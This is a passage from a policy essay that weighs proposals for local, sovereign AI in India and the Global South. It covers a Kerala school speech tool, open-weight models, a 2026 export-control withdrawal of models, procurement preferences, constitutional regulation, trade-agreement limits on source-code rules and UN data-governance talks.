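All of this runs on a desktop computer with eight gigabytes of memory and a four- to eight-core processor. A school needs the internet only once, to install the supporting software, and can load the rest from a USB stick. The design matches Gurumurthy's four dimensions quite well. The hardware is modest, recordings can stay in the school, teachers can inspect the rules, and no supplier can raise a per-pupil fee. The system advises the teacher instead of dealing directly with the child, which also limits the damage from a wrong assessment.

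Much less is known about whether it works. IT for Change has tried it as a proof of concept in "a small number" of government schools, with the state education department's support, and calls the results encouraging. It gives no figures for accuracy, teachers' time saved or pupils' progress. Its *Impact Study of KITE E-Cube English Language Lab* doesn't supply them either, because it covers a different Kerala programme, built around stories and activities.

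The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the program's assessments with those of experienced teachers listening to the same children. Speech recognition often struggles with children's voices and unfamiliar accents. It may also correct a child's grammar before the next step can detect the mistake, because it picks the most likely words.

The Kerala program also doesn't test the hardest part of Local AI, because it works in English, which has more training data than any other language. A tool for a language with few recordings would have no equivalent of Whisper to start from. The program still depends on large companies. IT for Change began building in a more efficient version of Whisper when OpenAI released one. This dependence is tolerable because the schools will still have the version they installed if OpenAI never releases another.

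IT for Change says the approach will help make educational technology greener, which is plausible but has not been measured. Thousands of old desktops can use more electricity than one efficient data centre doing the same work. The environmental benefit is clearest where schools already have the desktops.

### Cost and capability

A program that checks spoken English doesn't need a frontier model, but many other public tasks might. For those tasks, small systems have become harder to justify. Vipra and colleagues accepted in 2024 that larger models had so far been more capable, but they doubted that further growth would keep producing gains. They called the moment "an ideal juncture" to reconsider spending so much on large models.

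AI has become far more capable since then. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores don't separate the effect of size from that of better training methods, so they don't strictly refute the doubt about scale. But a government that had planned around weak models because of that doubt would have planned badly.

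Open-weight models give countries an alternative to training their own frontier models, even if AI progress doesn't slow down. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Vipra and colleagues cite an estimate of $630 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. A country that can download a near-frontier model has little reason to spend that much on a national one, and can put the money into adapting and running models.

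This also weakens an argument Gurumurthy made at the forum against her own hopes. She said that every prompt a user types helps to perfect the dominant models, so that "the small can never survive". If prompts gave such an overwhelming advantage, developers with fewer users should have fallen more than three months behind. Kimi was not made by a small local group, but a village cooperative can download it.

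Being three months behind may matter more than it sounds. In Anthropic's own table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, roughly half of Fable 5.2's score. A three-month-old model will usually be good enough for translation or crop advice, but it may not be for defending a bank against attackers who have the newest one.

Users who download a model have their own copy but still depend on others. A large model needs many GPUs and people who know how to run them, so a school desktop can't run it. Users may know little about the training data, and they get the next version only if the developer chooses to publish it. Because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, a country that wants the strongest downloadable model currently depends on a Chinese company's willingness to publish it.

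### When a foreign supplier withdraws

Events in June 2026 tested Gurumurthy's worry about foreign suppliers. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1.

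The T20 brief and the BehanBox interview both predate this incident, so the inferences here come from the incident and not from either source. It shows that a government can remove a leading model at short notice even when the company wants to keep selling it. A service contract would have been little help. A nineteen-day outage is a nuisance for an office that drafts letters with AI and could be serious for one that uses it to decide welfare claims. To prepare for such an outage, a ministry could keep a tested open-weight model ready on machines it controls and accept somewhat worse results for a few weeks. This would cost far less than building a national frontier model, so the incident doesn't show that every country needs one.

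Export controls would also affect domestic machines, but more slowly. If the United States stopped selling GPUs to India, the ones already in Indian data centres would keep working. Sahdev estimates that a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap within about eight. A national pool of GPUs would therefore give India time, perhaps enough to find another supplier.

Public infrastructure would be much less useful if the seller could switch off its chips remotely. Some American policymakers and researchers have proposed or studied on-chip mechanisms for remote monitoring and shutdown. Vipra and colleagues object that these would let one government disable another's AI systems and spy on its computing, and would push countries to build wasteful separate supply chains. The first objection looks stronger after June 2026 than it did in 2024.

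Their remedy, a ban on such controls without consensus, goes rather far. If consensus includes the country that a control is meant to restrain, that country has a veto. They accept that states might agree to remote verification for narrow, dangerous activities, such as building lethal autonomous weapons, because it could increase trust. The same reasoning seems to apply to an agreement on the most dangerous AI training runs, where each side would also want proof that the other was complying.

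### Misuse

People who want to do harm could also use cheap, open compute to adapt a downloaded model for cyberattacks, or to run surveillance on a scale they couldn't otherwise afford. Vipra and colleagues raise this objection themselves and respond by calling for an international agreement on autonomous weapons as a priority. They also argue that concentrated, closed supply chains don't prevent harmful uses of AI and mainly make beneficial ones more expensive.

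The first reply deals with only one kind of misuse. The second is right that concentration hasn't ended abuse, but concentration could still be stopping many people from misusing AI. High prices deter criminals as well as universities, and Vipra and colleagues offer no evidence about which group they deter more.

A public pool of computing power can be open without being anonymous. India already requires applicants to submit projects for approval, and a data centre's operator can stop a job, which nobody can do once a model is running on someone else's machine. However, approval depends on how well staff assess the applications, and it gives the state some of the oversight of individual computing that Vipra and colleagues distrust. The plan to sell India's spare GPU time around the world would test this approach, because commercial customers abroad might not go through the same approval.

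## What the proposals require of states and international law

A government that followed Gurumurthy's advice would have to build AI skills and infrastructure, buy AI without becoming dependent on the seller, regulate companies that know more than it does, and bargain with countries that benefit from the present system. Most of the specific measures for building and buying come from *Towards Regenerative AI*, so they are proposals that participants in Bengaluru discussed and Gurumurthy reviewed. She has stated her own positions on constitutional rights, training data and trade, often with Chami.

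### Building and buying

Shobhit S. and colleagues want governments to fund research on local problems in farming, health, language and public administration. Universities would have to reward researchers for working on such problems over many years, even when the work yields no product to sell. They also suggest that countries collaborate on basic AI research and keep the results non-proprietary, as physicists do at CERN. They propose tax credits for contributions to open-source AI, but an ordinary tax credit only reduces a tax bill, so it would help a profitable software company more than a university or cooperative that owes little tax.

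The proposals include global taxes on AI profits to pay for research and shared infrastructure in the long term. They don't specify a rate, who would collect the money, or how countries would divide it. AI profits would also be hard to define, since a company that uses AI to improve its search engine doesn't earn a separate AI profit. A developer that spends more than it earns would owe nothing. Governments would therefore have to fund the research and infrastructure from their own budgets at first.

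When governments buy AI, they would give preference to domestic systems and judge bids on labour standards, explainability, environmental impact and local skills as well as price. A ministry that gives domestic bidders a 10% preference, for example, would pay up to 110 rupees for a local system when an equally good foreign one costs 100. The extra ten rupees are well spent if the supplier learns enough to compete without help in a few years, but not if it resells a foreign model under an Indian name.

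Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026) turn the same aim into a rule in *AI Governance from the South*, a brief they wrote after a February 2026 roundtable in New Delhi that Gurumurthy helped design. They define a baseline as a condition that AI development must meet, and a red line as the point at which breaching that condition makes a system unacceptable. Red lines usually forbid particular uses of AI, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, but they extend them to the conditions under which companies make and sell AI.

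Shobhit S. and Sanjay's baseline on domestic capability calls for states to develop, deploy and buy AI in ways that build their own abilities in data, compute and models. The redline rules out adopting AI in a way that entrenches dependence on a few firms without developing those abilities. Read literally, it would stop a health ministry from buying a foreign tool that detects eye disease if nobody in the country learned how to build or check one, and patients would be worse off. The ministry would do better to buy the tool and negotiate for staff training and the right to move its data to another supplier. Shobhit S. and Sanjay don't specify how much domestic learning is enough, so a ministry can't yet use their redline to decide on a real purchase.

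### Regulating companies and protecting rights

Competition authorities in the Global South tend to act only after a dominant firm has distorted a market. Shobhit S. and colleagues want rules that apply earlier, such as requiring firms to share data and make their systems work with those of rivals. They also want legal safeguards, transparent appointments and secure budgets to protect the authorities' independence, because regulators may go easy on companies that might later employ them. Firms would have to show that their systems are safe and benefit the public before deploying them, so regulators would not have to prove harm afterwards.

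Shobhit S. and Sanjay add a baseline for public control. States must keep the power to shape who can use essential digital infrastructure and on what terms, and private companies must not have exclusive control that undermines accountability or human rights. This doesn't require state ownership. India's mostly private GPU pool might meet this baseline, since the government approves its subsidised users. A welfare database would fail to meet it if its private operator could bar officials from inspecting it.

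Gurumurthy and Chami base their own case for regulation on the Indian constitution. In Kalia's interview they argue that its right to equality goes beyond a ban on discrimination, because it also provides for affirmative action to make society more equal. They want to extend that right to AI through:

- a general law that applies fundamental rights to AI across the economy, including affirmative action for vulnerable groups;
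- specific laws for individual sectors;
- new bodies to enforce these rights;
- continuous checks on AI products after release.

A general law would matter because constitutional rights mostly restrain the state, and many of the systems that worry Gurumurthy and Chami belong to private companies. They also complain that Indian law doesn't deal with AI that profiles or harms whole groups, such as castes or women. For example, a lender's model might have no information about caste but reject applicants from certain streets, where most residents belong to one caste. An enforcement body that could compare thousands of decisions would see the pattern, while a rejected applicant would see only one refusal.

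Gurumurthy and Chami distrust one-time certification, and they are right that regulators have to keep monitoring a system like the one in this example. The model might treat castes equally in tests and stop doing so when the lender opens branches in new districts or retrains it on recent loans. But continuous checks cost much more than a single certificate, so the proposal would be more practical if it ranked systems by the harm they could do. A small regulator could then monitor lending and welfare systems closely and leave most office software alone.

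### Training data as an international commons

National law can't do much about a model that a company trained abroad on material from many countries. Gurumurthy and Chami therefore want a binding international framework to govern training data as a commons. It would cover the whole life of an AI system and "innovation capability", which presumably means that countries should gain the ability to build AI as well as some control over the data that goes into it. Copyright alone wouldn't achieve this, because it gives claims to individual authors and publishers, while much of what Gurumurthy and Chami want to protect, such as traditional knowledge, belongs to communities.

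They admit that they don't know how to reach such an agreement, and call this "the million-dollar question". The United States and China host most of the leading developers and would have to give something up by joining. A treaty without them could still bind countries that buy AI. These countries could bar a company from selling there unless it disclosed its training sources or paid into a common fund. Shobhit S. and colleagues similarly propose making technology transfer a condition of market access. They also want Southern countries to coordinate on trade and AI diplomacy without letting the largest of them dominate.

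Such a coalition would be hard to hold together because each member would gain by offering companies easier terms in return for a data centre. Even modest proposals have met resistance. Shobhit S. and Sanjay report that South Africa tried to bring labour and mineral extraction into AI governance when it chaired the G20, but that objections from advanced economies led to weaker language.

### How trade agreements limit regulation

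Governments can also give up some of their power to regulate when they sign trade agreements. An agreement may forbid a government to demand a program's source code as a condition of selling it in the country. It may also ban rules that require companies to store data locally, or open public tenders to foreign bidders on equal terms, which would rule out the 10% preference described above. Shobhit S. and colleagues warn that poorer countries are especially likely to accept such terms when they depend on foreign investment.

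Gurumurthy and Chami told Kalia that India's digital trade negotiations with Britain show its position is now "pretty close to the mainstream agenda pushed by the Big Tech lobby". The two countries signed the agreement in July 2025. The claim is accurate on source code. According to the UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 12*, the digital trade chapter prevents the two governments from making software owners transfer or disclose their code.

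The claim is much weaker on data flows, where India has kept more freedom than Gurumurthy and Chami's remark suggests. Britain obtained only an opportunity to negotiate rules on cross-border data and local storage if India agrees to similar rules with another trade partner. Jain listed data flows among India's main new commitments in *India-UK trade deal sets new benchmark*, but wrote before the text was public.

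Their view of where India is heading is better supported. Jain notes that only two of India's earlier trade agreements, with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had a digital trade chapter, and that both chapters were limited in scope or non-binding. Mukherjee (2025), in *India-UK CETA*, describes a shift from promises to "endeavour" towards firm obligations. India exports a lot of software, so foreign lobbying isn't the only possible reason for the shift. A note by the Indian law firm JSA, *India-UK Trade Agreement* (2025), counts Indian AI start-ups among those that gain from protection for their code, and concludes that India kept room to pursue domestic aims.

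The obstacle a source-code rule poses to an inspector depends partly on its exceptions. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for example, lets a regulator demand code for a specific investigation. Such an exception would help after a complaint but might not cover continuous checks. Much of the checking wouldn't need the code, though. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, so an inspector would usually learn more by running thousands of test cases and reading records of past decisions than by reading the code. Gurumurthy's complaint about trade rules would be stronger if she focused on clauses that block testing or access to decision records.

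Gurumurthy proposes keeping cross-border data flows out of trade negotiations altogether. In *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*, Gurumurthy (2026) argues that trade negotiators put market access ahead of the public interest, and that countries need time to build their own data industries before they open up. Under her alternative, "data flows with rights", data could cross borders only for stated purposes and on conditions that protect communities as well as individuals. She also wants to narrow trade-secret protection for datasets.

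Gurumurthy records an objection from the International Chamber of Commerce, which thinks countries can protect their sovereignty and still let data move freely by recognising each other's laws. That might work well for privacy, where two countries often want similar protections, but it does little for a country that worries about who profits from its data. Gurumurthy's remedy also has a drawback, because it takes away a concession that a poor country could trade for something it wants more, such as lower tariffs on its exports.

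### The UN working group on data governance

If trade negotiators don't set the rules for data, someone else has to. Gurumurthy wrote that submission for a UN working group she belongs to. The group grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN member states. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, it has 27 members from governments and 27 from business, universities, civil society and the technical community. They discuss principles for governing data, compatibility between data systems, the sharing of benefits, and cross-border flows.

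The group works by consensus, and its members disagreed from the start about its purpose. The United States wanted the group to share information and help countries build skills. It opposed writing universal principles because it thought each state should govern data at home. If members can't agree on an issue, the chair will describe the disagreement in a note. This allows the group to finish a report, though the report may commit members to little.

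By late 2026 the group appears to have reached no agreed conclusions. Its original plan ended with a sixth meeting in April 2026, but according to UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, the meeting scheduled for 4–5 November was still part of preparing the report. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data quotes a line from an early draft stating that AI depends on the quality, provenance and accountability of data and calling for coordinated governance. Few would object to this, but it falls far short of a binding commons.

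The UN still has one advantage for weak states in that they are already members. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, points out that most other bodies dealing with AI choose who may join. But membership doesn't guarantee influence. Some delegations lack the expertise to follow a technical negotiation, and some governments can't afford to send anyone. Schoemaker wants support for these countries before the UN reviews the Compact in 2027.

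### Weak states, abusive states and limited budgets

Governments short of skilled staff would find these proposals hard to carry out. Shobhit S. and colleagues acknowledge that public authorities often can't scrutinise vendors' claims. Requiring companies to prove safety and benefit before deployment would shift some of the work to them, but officials would still have to recognise inadequate proof. Hiring more experts would help if ministries could keep them. Shobhit S. and Sanjay cite a finding that over two-thirds of AI researchers now work in the private sector, up from less than half in 2001.

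The best reply in Gurumurthy's circle is that governments can build capacity gradually through procurement and regulation. It would be more convincing if it set out what to do first, since a weak state might otherwise pass all the laws without enforcing any. A ministry with two engineers can't audit a large model, but it can refuse a contract that forbids it to publish how the system performs. Shobhit S. and colleagues criticize such secrecy clauses. They also suggest extending freedom-of-information law to AI in public services, so that journalists and universities could do some of the scrutiny. Continuous checks and market-wide rules could come later.

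A capable state may be more dangerous than a weak one, because the public control that stops a company from cutting off a welfare service also gives officials more power over the people who use it. Gurumurthy and Chami include clandestine state surveillance among the ways people already use AI as a weapon. The redlines in Shobhit S. and Sanjay's brief would ban mass surveillance, including facial recognition and predictive policing, and its baselines would put other police uses under independent oversight. The constitutional argument also helps, because citizens can enforce fundamental rights against their own government. Both protections depend on courts and watchdogs that the government can't easily control, and many countries don't have them.

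Gurumurthy's ideas about collective rights make this problem harder. In her UN submission, she calls for a right of "communities and nations" to decide how to use their data, as though the two would normally agree. To support going beyond individual privacy, she cites a submission in which Iran argues that societies hold rights over the data they produce. An authoritarian government could easily use the same argument to justify collecting data about dissidents. Gurumurthy says that collective rights should exist alongside individual ones, and that communities should be able to opt out of datasets. She doesn't explain who would decide when a community wants to opt out and its government refuses.

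Domestic monopolies are a similar risk. Shobhit S. and colleagues recognise that creating national champions can reproduce dependence, and they want to support small firms, cooperatives and public bodies instead. But preferential procurement could also create a champion if one local company kept winning the contracts. Governments could reduce that risk by dividing large contracts and setting an end date for the preference. A government also has reasons to regulate a company leniently when it is the company's customer and shareholder. It would therefore have to let the competition authority act against companies in which the state owns shares, such as Sarvam if India's reported plan goes ahead.

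Public money is the hardest constraint, since a rupee spent on AI can't also pay for a nurse or a teacher. Shobhit S. and colleagues mention "restricted fiscal space" but don't compare the benefits of AI with those of other spending. The global tax they propose would help, but it doesn't exist. According to Schoemaker, the UN has proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. That is about 1.5% of the $202.3 billion that Shobhit S. and Sanjay say was invested in the AI sector in 2025.

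The more useful reply is that governments should often not buy AI at all. Shobhit S. and colleagues want officials to ask first whether a task needs AI, and they cite welfare administration as a case where it may not. If the law already sets out who is eligible for a benefit, an algorithm that predicts eligibility can add cost and mistakes, and a simpler program or a few more clerks might do better. That test would save some money for clinics and schools, but a finance minister would still have to choose between an AI system and a new clinic when both would work well.
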